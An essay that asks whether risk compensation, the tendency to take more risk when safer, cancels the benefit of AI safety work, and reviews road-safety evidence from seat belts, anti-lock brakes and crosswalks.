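# Risk Compensation and AI Safety Work: Does the Argument Prove Too Much?

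## What risk compensation is, and what it means for an argument to prove too much

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when something makes them safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a skier with a helmet may pick a steeper run. Most of the research on it concerns road safety, where some improvements prevented fewer crashes than engineers had calculated. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American car safety regulation had saved no lives because drivers drove more dangerously in response.

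In the 2020s, people who study the dangers of AI began to ask whether the same thing could happen with their own work. AI safety work is work that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm at a given level of capability and deployment, for instance by training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. AI companies choose how capable to make their systems and how widely to deploy them, and fear of accidents can make them more cautious about both. If safety work reduces that fear, a company may build a more capable system or deploy it more widely than it otherwise would have, and lose some or all of the added safety.

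The worry predates both AI and Peltzman. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a chapter of his book on traffic safety, Leonard Evans (1991) traces it to the 1930s, when the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks wrote that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and keeps only the same relative margin as before. By 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed was answering people who thought better roads were a waste of effort because motorists would simply drive faster on them. Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some tendency to do this, but saw no reason why it should return the number of accidents to exactly its previous level.

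### The argument and the seat belt reply

Written out in full, the argument against AI safety work has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety work makes an AI system less likely to cause harm at a given level of capability and deployment.
2. Developers hold back from more capable systems and wider deployment partly because they fear that harm.
3. Safety work eases the fear, so developers build more capable systems and deploy them more widely.
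4. The danger that this adds is at least as great as the danger that the safety work removed.
5. Therefore safety work does not lower the total risk from AI, and it may raise it.

Recent papers make parts of this argument. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a critique of the AI industry's approach to safety, notes that seat belts and similar features can lead operators to behave more riskily, and draws a parallel with narrow technical improvements to AI. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which examines safety interventions on groups of language models in 16 languages, uses a stronger idea, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's 1982 theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to return to a target level of risk. The paper proposes that a similar dynamic applies to interventions on language models, but it studies how the models behave, not what their developers decide. It also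 says that Peltzman found a partial offset, when he had claimed a virtually complete one. The difference matters because a partial offset does not support premise 4.

Critics of the argument say it proves too much, because the same reasoning, applied to cars, would show that seat belts save nobody, when in fact they have saved a great many lives. A seat belt makes a driver less likely to die in a given crash. Drivers hold back from speeding partly because they fear dying. On this reasoning, the belt eases that fear, so they drive faster, and the danger this adds is at least as great as the danger the belt removed. The critics conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, and that the AI version deserves no more trust than the version about cars.

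An argument proves too much when its reasoning would equally establish something known to be false. Scott Alexander (2013) gives a simple example in *Proving Too Much*. Someone says that nobody can be an atheist, because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. But it is also impossible to disprove the existence of Bigfoot, so by the same reasoning nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot either. Alexander likes this kind of reply because it refutes an argument quickly, without a long inquiry into its premises. Commenters on his essay pointed out that it shows that an argument is flawed but not where, and that it depends on the two cases really being alike.

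In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi asks anyone who says an argument proves too much to specify what they mean. They might mean that the argument is invalid (its conclusion would not follow even if its premises were true), that a premise is false, or only that the premises give inconclusive support.

The choice matters for the argument about AI safety work. People often leave out premise 4 and go straight from "developers will respond" to "so nothing is gained". That version is invalid, because drivers can respond a little to seat belts and still end up much safer. With premise 4 included, the conclusion follows by simple subtraction. In the seat belt case, though, the matching premise is false, because drivers gave back less safety than the belts provided.

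It doesn't follow that premise 4 is false of AI developers. In Mizrahi's pattern, the critic would infer that premise 4 or some other premise is false. That inference works for God and Bigfoot because both arguments rest on the same principle, that nobody may disbelieve what nobody can disprove. No such principle connects drivers with AI companies. How much faster drivers go when they wear seat belts and how much further companies go when they feel reassured are separate factual questions. The charge of inconclusive support still stands against anyone who accepts premise 4 only because it sounds plausible that people respond to safety, since that sounded just as plausible about drivers.

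### How much safety the response takes away

Premise 4 is a claim about size, and Evans supplies a formula for putting a size on it. Take the safety improvement that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour, and call it ΔS<sub>Eng</sub>. Call the improvement that actually occurs ΔS<sub>Act</sub>. Then

ΔS<sub>Act</sub> = (1 + f) × ΔS<sub>Eng</sub>

where f, the feedback parameter, stands for the response of the users. If they do not respond, f is zero and the engineers' estimate is correct. The offset is the share of the improvement that changed behaviour takes away, so an f of −0.25 is an offset of 25%. For a measure that should cut risk by 40%, the formula gives:

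| f | Offset | What happens to risk | Usual description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | falls by 40% | as expected |
| −0.25 | 25% | falls by 30% | partial offset |
| −1 | 100% | stays where it was | full offset |
| −1.5 | 150% | rises by 20% | more than full offset |

The parameter can also be positive. Fastening a belt might remind a driver that crashes happen and so encourage more careful driving, in which case the measure works better than the engineers expected. A Swedish study in the same chapter illustrates a partial offset. Drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip, so they were still less likely to skid.

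In these terms, Wilde's theory requires f to be −1 for every measure. Evans listed 24 comparisons of actual with expected changes in safety, and the results ranged from better than expected to perverse. He thought this spread alone was enough to dismiss the theory. He also preferred the term "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation", partly because the older term suggests a narrower range of reactions than researchers have found, and partly because it implies that the cause is known. His formula measures only how far the actual change in safety differed from the expected one, not why.

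The formula also can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies a value for f. Evans thinks f can be found only by observation after the measure is in place, and usually with great difficulty. This is even harder for AI, because a road researcher can compare thousands of drivers who have a device with thousands who lack it, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they all learn of the same safety research at about the same time.

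### More use instead of riskier use

A driver can offset the safety gained from a seat belt by driving more, even while driving just as carefully. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to thinking about catastrophic risks from AI, breaks risk down into hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three interact. A seat belt reduces vulnerability, but a belted driver who speeds up increases the hazard, and one who takes more trips increases exposure. Economists call the amount of driving the activity level and distinguish it from the care taken on each trip. For an AI system, the activity level would be the number of copies running or the number of tasks people give them.

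If risk per use falls by a fraction r, total harm returns to its old level when use grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Use must therefore grow by 67% to cancel a 40% fall in risk per use, and tenfold to cancel a 90% fall. This makes large improvements much harder to cancel through increased use than small ones, at least where growth in use has a natural limit. Hardly anyone will drive ten times as far because cars have become safer, but a company with enough computers can far more easily give ten times as many people access to its software.

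The two kinds of response also compound. Suppose a measure should cut risk per use by 90%, but users grow careless enough to cancel a quarter of that reduction. Risk per use then falls by only 67.5%, and total harm returns to its original level if use grows about threefold, rather than the tenfold it would take if users were as careful as before.

These calculations treat harm as proportional to use, which is reasonable for road deaths. If a catastrophe can happen only once, and each of n independent uses has probability p of causing it, the chance that it happens is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. While that chance is small, it is very close to n × p, so the same break-even figures hold. The extra use is less reassuring, though. Ten times as many flights for the same number of deaths is good for travellers, but ten times as much use of an AI system for the same chance of losing everything is good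 only if the person judging it values the added benefits. Someone whose sole aim is to prevent the catastrophe gains nothing from the extra use.

### Other ways safety work could backfire

Safety work can also achieve less than expected because of crowding out, which differs from risk compensation and happens when safety work by one group leads another to do less of it. Suppose an outside institute adds the work of ten researchers, and a company responds by moving four of its own to other projects. Total safety work rises by six researchers instead of ten. The system is less safe than the institute hoped, but the company has not chosen a more capable system or a wider release. In the formula, crowding out reduces the expected improvement, while f describes what people do with the improvement once they have it.

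Safety research can also produce capability gains directly. Hendrycks and Mazeika call these "capabilities externalities" and give the example of training models on what users prefer. Users prefer smarter models, so the training tends to make the model more capable in general. Work on truthfulness can have the same effect when it consists of making the model more accurate. Unlike risk compensation, which changes what a developer is willing to do, these gains increase what it is able to do, regardless of its attitude to danger. One technique can have both effects if it makes a model more useful and its developer more comfortable about releasing it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how a new method affects general capabilities as well as safety, and they cite the detection of unusual inputs as an area where safety can improve without much gain in capability.

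False reassurance, a belief that risk has fallen further than it has, is harder to separate from risk compensation because the two work together. A developer can judge a safety improvement correctly and choose to offset part of it, but if it overestimates the improvement, it can offset more than it intends. Suppose a measure cuts risk by 10% and the developer believes it cuts risk by 40%. The developer decides to give up half of the supposed reduction and expands deployment by a third, expecting risk to end up 20% lower than at the start. Risk is actually 20% higher, since 0.9 × 4/3 is 1.2. The developer meant to offset only half of the reduction but offset 300% of the real one. Better information would correct this mistake, but it would not change the behaviour of a developer who understood the risk and accepted it.

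In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false perception of safety and so leads to earlier deployment. They replied that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort, and some had no safety team at all, but that the field should watch for this problem in future. The leading developers now employ safety teams and publish their results, so there is much more that could give false reassurance.

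*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive model of the ways safety breakthroughs can fail to make AI safer, takes the moderate position that risk compensation usually erodes the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, and gives seat belts as an example. Wider doubts about safety work are current as well. In June 2026 Elias Schmied, in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, set out eight that he takes seriously:

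- Regulation could be bad, and governance work could raise the risk of war or concentrate power.
- Activism could turn people against the cause.
- A takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make them hostile.
- AI systems may themselves have interests that count morally.
- Weak or misleading work could create a false sense of security.
- The field could lose its integrity as it grows.
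- Safety research could speed up AI progress.

Capability gains and false reassurance are both there. Risk compensation by a developer who judges the danger correctly is not, at least by name.

Schmied also lists worries he thinks minor, including that safety efforts might slow down only the careful companies. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* raises the same worry, arguing that without regulation only cautious companies adopt new safeguards, so they fall behind and a reckless company takes the lead. This is not risk compensation either, because nobody takes more risk in response to a system becoming safer. Schmied thinks events have somewhat falsified the argument, since Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, has taken the lead.

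He thinks there is "maybe" a 60% chance that AI safety efforts have been net positive so far, but says this estimate is based on very little and could easily change. It covers everything on the list, from activism to the moral standing of machines, so it isn't an estimate of how much developers offset safety gains by taking more risks.

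## Seat belts: the claim that regulation saved no lives, and the later tests

The seat belt reply works only if riskier driving offset less than all of the safety that belts provided. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, concluded that American drivers had offset practically all of it. Researchers have been testing that conclusion since then with better data and methods.

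### Peltzman's study

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit new cars with safety devices. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter on the work of Peltzman and a colleague, lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Only the brakes help prevent a crash, while the other devices make one easier to survive. The rules didn't require people to wear the belts, and no state made drivers wear them until New York did in December 1984.

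Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, which means that the devices should have cut deaths by about a sixth. The engineers assumed that people would drive the new cars exactly as they had driven the old ones. Peltzman tested this in three steps:

1. He fitted an equation to death rates from the years before the rules, relating them to economic, demographic and other conditions.
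2. He put the conditions of the later years into the equation, to predict what the death rate would have been without the rules.
3. He compared the prediction with the actual death rate, both for all deaths together and for vehicle occupants and other people separately.

If the engineers were right, the actual death rate should have been well below Peltzman's prediction. It was about the same, and the result he stated most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer occupants had died than he predicted, but more pedestrians had, and there were more non-fatal accidents. He took this as a sign that drivers who felt better protected were taking more risks, partly at the expense of people outside the car.

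Peltzman's abstract, quoted in full in the LibreTexts economics textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation*, contains two qualifications that people often leave out. The shift of deaths from occupants to pedestrians appeared in national figures over time but not in comparisons between states. He also said the engineers' estimates were too high both because drivers responded to the rules and because people would have bought some of the safety equipment without them. To the extent that they would have, the rules achieved less than the engineers thought even if nobody drove differently, so risk compensation can't account for the whole shortfall.

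Peltzman published a longer version, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In it, he described the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

### Why drivers might trade safety for speed

*Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) traces the theory behind Peltzman's study to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber, and credits Peltzman with thinking it through more fully. Peltzman compared driving to the choice between leisure and income. Drivers can arrive earlier, and perhaps enjoy more thrills, only by accepting a greater chance of dying. He called what they gain "driving intensity". A device that makes crashes less deadly reduces the risk of driving more intensely, so drivers do more of it, just as people usually buy more of something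 when its price falls. The economist Armen Alchian illustrated the same idea in reverse by proposing that every steering wheel be fitted with a spear pointing at the driver's heart, which he predicted would greatly reduce tailgating.

LibreTexts turns this into a small model. Let R be the risk of an accident, between 0 and 1, I the driving intensity, and S the quality of the car's safety features. The driver can choose any combination for which

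I = S × R

and wants intensity but dislikes risk, so that the driver's satisfaction is

U = (1 − R) × I

With S = 1, the driver's best choice is a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The textbook uses absurdly high risks to make its graphs easier to read.) If better technology raises S to 2, an engineer who assumes that intensity will stay at 0.5 expects the risk to fall to 25%. But the driver's best choice is now an intensity of 1, which keeps the risk at 50% and completely offsets the improvement.

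The full offset in this result depends on the particular formula for satisfaction, so the result supports Peltzman less strongly than it appears to. Substituting the first equation into the second gives U = S × R × (1 − R). Since S only multiplies the rest, the best value of R is one half however safe the car becomes. A small change to the setup removes the full offset. If traffic and speed limits stop the driver from going above an intensity of 0.6, for example, the best choice in the safer car is 0.6, at a risk of 30%. The driver has then given back only a fifth of the improvement that the engineer expected. The textbook also concludes that theory can't determine how large the offset will be.

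The model also includes only one person. A seat belt protects the driver but not pedestrians, so if belted drivers speed up, pedestrians face more risk. If drivers offset all of their own safety gain, total deaths would rise.

### The early replies

Critics first attacked Peltzman's equation. H. C. Joksch rebuilt it for *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, a published exchange between the two men (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976). He thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and he found the equation too unstable to use for prediction. This is a serious objection because nobody can observe what the death rate in 1970 would have been without safety rules. If Peltzman's equation predicted too low a rate, the rules would seem to have achieved nothing even if they had saved thousands of people. Joksch also built his own trend model of pedestrian deaths to show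 how easily such models can mislead.

The following year Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people whom reckless car drivers were supposedly killing, although motorcyclist deaths can also rise because more people ride motorcycles. Robertson changed the model to allow for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, and removed some indirect measures that he thought were distorting it. He then found, in contrast to Peltzman, that regulation had substantially reduced occupant deaths and left pedestrian deaths unchanged.

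In *Automobile safety regulation*, a later reply to a critic, Robertson (1984) applied a revised model to more data. He estimated the number of lives saved at about 45,000 for 1975 to 1978, close to his earlier estimates, and at 105,000 for 1975 to 1982.

Other economists reached similar conclusions in the mid-1980s:

- Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to the model behind the main no-benefit finding altered its result considerably. Their own analysis of death rates suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.
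- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used national figures over time, as Peltzman had. They found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the devices appeared to "swamp" it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated Peltzman's own basic model again with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

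By 1985 several researchers had found a large net saving, although they disagreed about whether drivers had responded at all. Most of them still used an equation to estimate what would have happened without the rules, so Joksch's warning about such equations applied to them too. Semmens and Kresich (1987), in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, made this point from the sceptics' side. American deaths per mile had been falling by roughly 3% a year since 1925, and they saw no break in the trend that anyone could credit to regulation. They conceded that this didn't show the rules to be useless. A steady trend is weak evidence either way, since one cause of improvement can replace another without visibly changing the trend.

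Official totals can't settle the matter either. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. But the agency starts with the deaths that happened and calculates how many more people would have died without the devices. That method provides little evidence about whether wearing belts led drivers to cause some of the crashes.

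### Deaths outside the car

A seat belt protects a car's occupants in a crash, but it may also lead the driver to have more crashes. Researchers could isolate the second effect by studying pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts can affect only by changing how others drive. If belts make people drive dangerously, more pedestrians and cyclists should die when more drivers wear belts.

Andrew Harvey and James Durbin found that after Britain made seat belts compulsory, deaths fell by 18% among drivers and by 25% among front-seat passengers. Semmens and Kresich point out that the same study also found increases in deaths of 8% among pedestrians, 13% among cyclists and 27% among back-seat passengers, most of whom had the same drivers as before but no new protection. These early results fit the pattern Peltzman had predicted. But they come from one law in one country, so other changes on British roads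 at about that time could have contributed.

Researchers in the United States got mixed results. One group found fewer deaths per accident after New Jersey's belt law, but significantly more accidents. Others found that belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants, and still others found that the laws increased deaths among people outside the car.

The test can also miss some risk compensation. A driver who speeds on an empty rural highway endangers hardly anyone outside the car, so the added danger would show up only as a smaller fall in occupant deaths. Researchers therefore have to look at deaths among both occupants and people outside the car.

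### Cohen and Einav on state belt laws

State belt laws allowed a better test. After New York passed a general belt law in 1984, every other state except New Hampshire did the same, but at different times over more than a decade. Researchers could therefore compare states with a belt law to states still without one in the same year. The laws also differed in strength. A primary law lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while a secondary law lets them fine the driver only after stopping the car for some other offence.

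*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) analysed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Cohen and Einav also collected figures on belt use, mostly from observers who had counted wearers at intersections. These figures matter because, in Peltzman's theory, drivers respond to wearing a belt, not to the law itself.

Where more people wore belts, more people died, both inside and outside cars. This fits Peltzman's claim, but it could also be because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself over time, the association reversed for occupants and disappeared or reversed for everyone else. They then used only the changes in belt use that resulted from the laws, to exclude cases where people buckled up because the roads had become more dangerous. This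 works only if states did not pass their laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav looked for evidence that states had done so and found none.

Using this method, they found fewer deaths among occupants with greater belt use, and no statistically significant change in deaths among non-occupants. The result was the same when they looked at pedestrians alone, and when they counted accidents instead of deaths in 17 states over six years. They think earlier researchers found a Peltzman effect because they had not accounted for the fact that danger can lead people to wear belts. Garbacz, for example, rejected the effect in 1985 but found signs of it in the early 1990s using data on belt use.

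Cohen and Einav also measured the effect of the laws directly. Secondary laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and reduced the occupant death rate by about 4%. Primary laws raised belt use by about 22 points and reduced the occupant death rate by about 6%.

Cohen and Einav also found a result that did not fit the rest. Primary seat belt laws were associated with a rise of between 8% and 9% in deaths outside the car when they measured the change proportionally. The association persisted in different subsets of the data but vanished when they measured the change in absolute terms. They call it a puzzle and suspect that something other than belts caused it, though they don't know what.

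### The same laws with data to 2019

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states switched from a secondary to a primary law. They also used a newer statistical method, because the standard one can give misleading estimates when a law's effect varies between states or grows over time. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method.

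Their main estimates show no clear change in non-occupant deaths and, though imprecise, rule out a full offset from primary laws. In the states that went straight to a primary law, occupant deaths had outnumbered non-occupant deaths by almost five to one. Non-occupant deaths would have had to rise by more than 40% to cancel a 9% fall in occupant deaths. The margin of error allows a rise of about 13% at most.

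Some of their alternative calculations do show a rise. The table lists these alongside the matching results for longer periods. "Proportional" means they measured proportional changes, and "weighted" means states with more people counted for more.

| Type of law | Years and method | Occupant deaths | Non-occupant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary from the start | 1983–97, proportional | −5% | +10% |
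| Primary from the start | 1983–2019, proportional | −7% | +8%, not significant |
| Secondary | 1983–2019, proportional, newer method | −1%, not significant | +5% |
| Secondary | 1983–2019, weighted, newer method | −2% | +8% |
| Upgrade to primary | 1983–97, weighted | −1%, not significant | +14% |
| Upgrade to primary | 1983–2019, weighted | −4% | +3%, not significant |
| Upgrade to primary | 1983–2019, weighted, newer method | −2%, not significant | +9% |

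In states that went straight to a primary law, even the largest of these rises would offset only part of the lives saved. Many more occupants die than people outside the car, so a 10% rise in deaths outside cancels only about two fifths of the lives saved inside.

The upgrades are more troubling because, in the data to 1997, the added deaths outside the car outnumber the lives saved inside it, an apparent offset of more than 100%. But only six jurisdictions had upgraded by then, three of them in the last three months of 1997. California, which upgraded in 1993, dominates any calculation that weights states by population. With data to 2019, the standard method shows about six lives saved inside cars for every one lost outside them. The newer method shows a much narrower gain, and its estimated fall in occupant deaths can't be distinguished from chance.

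With this many calculations, some results will be significant by chance. But chance should produce falls as well as rises, and every significant change Anderson and colleagues found among people outside the car was a rise. Some risk compensation in response to belt laws therefore remains possible, especially where a state tightened an existing law.

### Whether drivers respond only after a delay

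A defender of Peltzman could say that drivers need time to adjust. Someone who has just started wearing a belt may drive as before for a year or two and speed up only after getting used to feeling safer. Peltzman and others had warned in the 1970s and later that the long-term effects of safety laws might differ from the short-term ones. If they were right, the benefit should shrink over time.

Anderson and colleagues tracked deaths year by year around the start of each primary law and found that the benefit grew over time. Occupant deaths were about 5% lower in the year a law took effect and almost 9% lower after four or more years. With the newer method, the reduction grew from about 4%, which was not statistically significant on its own, to about 8%, which was. Deaths outside the car stayed flat. In the years before a law, neither group showed a trend that could explain the later difference.

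If more people wore belts each year, the added protection could hide increasingly careless driving. Cohen and Einav found no sign of this in the data to 1997, where belt use jumped when a law came in and the passing of time had no further effect. A delayed increase in careless driving should also have killed more pedestrians and cyclists, which did not happen. The one gap is that Anderson and colleagues group all years from the fourth onwards together, so a change that began only after 15 years, for example, would be hard to see.

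### What a death rate per mile leaves out

Both studies of state laws measure deaths per mile driven. That is the right way to test whether people drive more dangerously, but it doesn't capture any extra deaths from people driving more.

A small increase in driving can cancel out a fall in deaths per mile. Total deaths stay the same after a 5% fall if people drive about 5% further, and after a 9% fall if they drive about 10% further. Deaths per mile and deaths per head of population can diverge widely. According to Semmens and Kresich, deaths per mile in the United States fell by more than four fifths between 1925 and 1985, while deaths per head were 19 per 100,000 in both years.

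They suggest that feeling safer may have encouraged people to travel more. Possibly it did, but people had many other reasons to drive more in 1985 than in 1925, including that far more of them owned cars. Wearing a seat belt costs nothing per trip and doesn't make the trip faster, so it is hard to see why belts would lead to 10% more driving, and none of these studies measured whether they did.

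### How much of the benefit drivers gave back

Peltzman no longer defends his original estimate. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview in Chicago Booth Review (2016), he called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still holds that people respond to safety rules, and says the continuing debate is about how much. He also complained that people thought he opposed seat belts, though he had never told anyone not to wear one. Randall Kroszner, an economist at the same business school, writes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that belts did save lives, but that more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

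Leonard Evans thinks drivers offset very little of the safety benefit of seat belts by driving differently. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, he puts the feedback parameter f for compulsory belt wearing between −0.1 and 0.2, which allows for an offset of 10% at most. He rules out a value near −1, which would mean that drivers offset the whole benefit. The range is his judgement rather than a calculated result, and he bases it on three kinds of evidence. Deaths fell after belt laws by about as much as he would expect if nobody drove differently. In field studies, drivers who wore belts because the law made them behaved the way researchers estimated non-wearers did. On a test track, people did not systematically change their speed when they put on a belt or took one off.

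Cohen and Einav's results look less favourable at first. They estimate that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government estimated 5,536. A rough calculation for primary laws gives a similar gap. If belts prevent 45% of deaths in crashes, raising belt use from 30% to 52% should reduce occupant deaths by about 11%. Cohen and Einav found a reduction of about 6%, which would make f roughly −0.5.

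Belt laws may have saved fewer lives than expected because of who obeyed them, rather than because people drove worse. Cautious people are more likely to obey a new belt law and already have fewer crashes, so putting belts on them saves fewer lives than putting belts on average drivers. Evans allowed for this when he estimated how many lives would be saved, which is one reason his f is so close to zero. The gap between expected and actual lives saved is also smaller in data covering more years. If primary laws reduce occupant deaths by 9%, the highest estimate Anderson and colleagues give, the same calculation puts f at about −0.2, even without allowing for who obeys the law.

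## Safety measures whose benefit was largely or wholly lost

Riskier behavior has offset most or all of the benefit of some safety measures, though it offset little of the benefit of seat belts. These cases make the fourth premise of the argument against AI safety work more plausible. That premise holds that the response to a safety measure adds at least as much danger as the measure removed. Most of the cases involve individuals on the road, and one involves companies deciding how much danger to accept.

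### Quicker cars and shorter gaps

In 1976, Leonard Evans and his colleague Robert Herman ran one of the simplest tests, which Evans describes in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. A driver waited in a car where two private roads crossed, while another car approached from the side at a constant speed. Evans and Herman wanted to know the last moment at which the driver would still be willing to cross in front of it. They could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. Each driver alternated between series with and without the restriction, making several practice starts before each series to get used to the difference.

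With the quick version, a driver who crossed at the same moment as before would have had 0.50 seconds more to spare. But drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they kept only 0.13 seconds of the extra margin. The feedback parameter f is therefore −0.37/0.50, or −0.74, meaning that drivers' behavior offset 74% of the added margin.

Since the same people drove both versions, differences between cautious and reckless drivers can't explain the result. The main doubt is whether seconds of margin are a good measure of safety, because crash risk may not fall in proportion to the margin. An offset of 74% in seconds could be a larger or smaller offset in crashes. The practice starts also taught drivers exactly how much quicker the car was, and few people know this so precisely on an ordinary road.

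### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer and usually stops in a shorter distance on a wet road. They did very well on test tracks. In 1986 a German researcher, Langwieder, used past crash records to predict that severe crashes in Germany would fall by 10% to 15% if every car had anti-lock brakes.

German insurers found that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy the brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. They were testing the theory of risk homeostasis, which implied that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. They collected accident records from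 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986.

The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The brakes seem to have prevented some types of accident and led to more of others. In a review of the research, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other people to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers were compensating, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes helped in certain conditions.

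If safety means the number of accidents, f was about −1. Evans thinks the brakes still reduced harm, because the accidents they seem to have caused were less severe than the ones they prevented. But Vrolix reports that the researchers followed the same taxi company for another year and found no difference in the number or severity of accidents, except that taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads.

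The trial is also weaker evidence against Langwieder's forecast than it seems. He was predicting severe crashes among all German drivers, whereas the trial counted crashes of every kind among taxi drivers, who can earn more by driving faster. And a true fall of 10% would be hard to distinguish from no fall in one company's accident records.

Later researchers had far more crashes to work with. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) compared seven General Motors models that had anti-lock brakes in 1992 but not in 1991. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase appears to offset almost all of the reduction, but risk compensation is probably not the cause. A car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room to stop, and that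 driver may have ordinary brakes. If so, the problem should shrink as more cars get anti-lock brakes.

Evans also found that cars with anti-lock brakes had a 39% higher risk of rolling over, relative to their risk of other crashes. Farmer and colleagues, in a 1997 study that Vrolix describes, found that these cars had fewer crashes that killed people outside the car, but 24% more that killed their own occupants. This is the opposite of the effect Sam Peltzman thought car safety rules had. In Australia, Delaney and Newstead found that increases in some types of crash cancelled out decreases in others.

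Riskier driving could explain the extra rollovers, but so could the brakes. A car with locked wheels slides more or less straight ahead. Anti-lock brakes let drivers keep steering, so they may swerve off the road in a panic, even if they were driving as carefully as before. Crash records can't easily separate these explanations, so observations of how people drive are more informative. In Oslo, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. In a Canadian test with 81 people, those who had been shown how much control the brakes gave them drove faster around a curve than those who had not.

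### Crosswalks, railway crossings and traffic lights

Painted crosswalks may have made crossing the road more dangerous. A 1972 study by Herms compared 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks in San Diego, none of them at traffic lights or stop signs. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at the marked crosswalks and 31 at the unmarked ones, killing 18 and 3 respectively. More people used the marked crosswalks, but drivers still hit about twice as many pedestrians per user there.

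In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans calls Herms's crosswalk findings clear evidence that a safety measure greatly reduced safety. He suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel secure while drivers became no more careful. But Herms did not randomly assign which crosswalks were painted. A city is more likely to mark a crosswalk where it already expects accidents, so the marked ones might have been more dangerous even without the paint.

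The later studies that Vrolix reviews suggest that the type of road matters a great deal:

- Zegeer and colleagues (2002) compared 1,000 marked crosswalks with 1,000 similar unmarked ones in 30 American cities. On two-lane roads they found no significant difference. On roads with more lanes and over 10,000 vehicles a day, the marked crosswalks had higher crash rates, and the gap widened as traffic increased.
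- Koepsell and colleagues (2002) studied pedestrians aged 65 or over. Where there was no signal or stop sign, drivers were three times as likely to hit them in a marked crosswalk as in an unmarked one. Where there was a signal or stop sign, the paint made no difference.
- Jones and Tomcheck (2000) looked at 104 intersections in Los Angeles where road resurfacing had removed the markings. Pedestrian accidents fell by 61%, though some of that fall could have come from people crossing elsewhere.

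On wide roads, Zegeer and colleagues often found accidents in which one driver stops to let a pedestrian cross and a driver in the next lane, whose view the stopped car may block, hits the pedestrian. Pedestrians who trust the markings may be less likely to check the second lane, which would be a case of false reassurance. It's hard to put a value on f here because the markings don't physically stop cars. If they would have made little difference with everyone behaving as before, there was hardly any benefit to offset.

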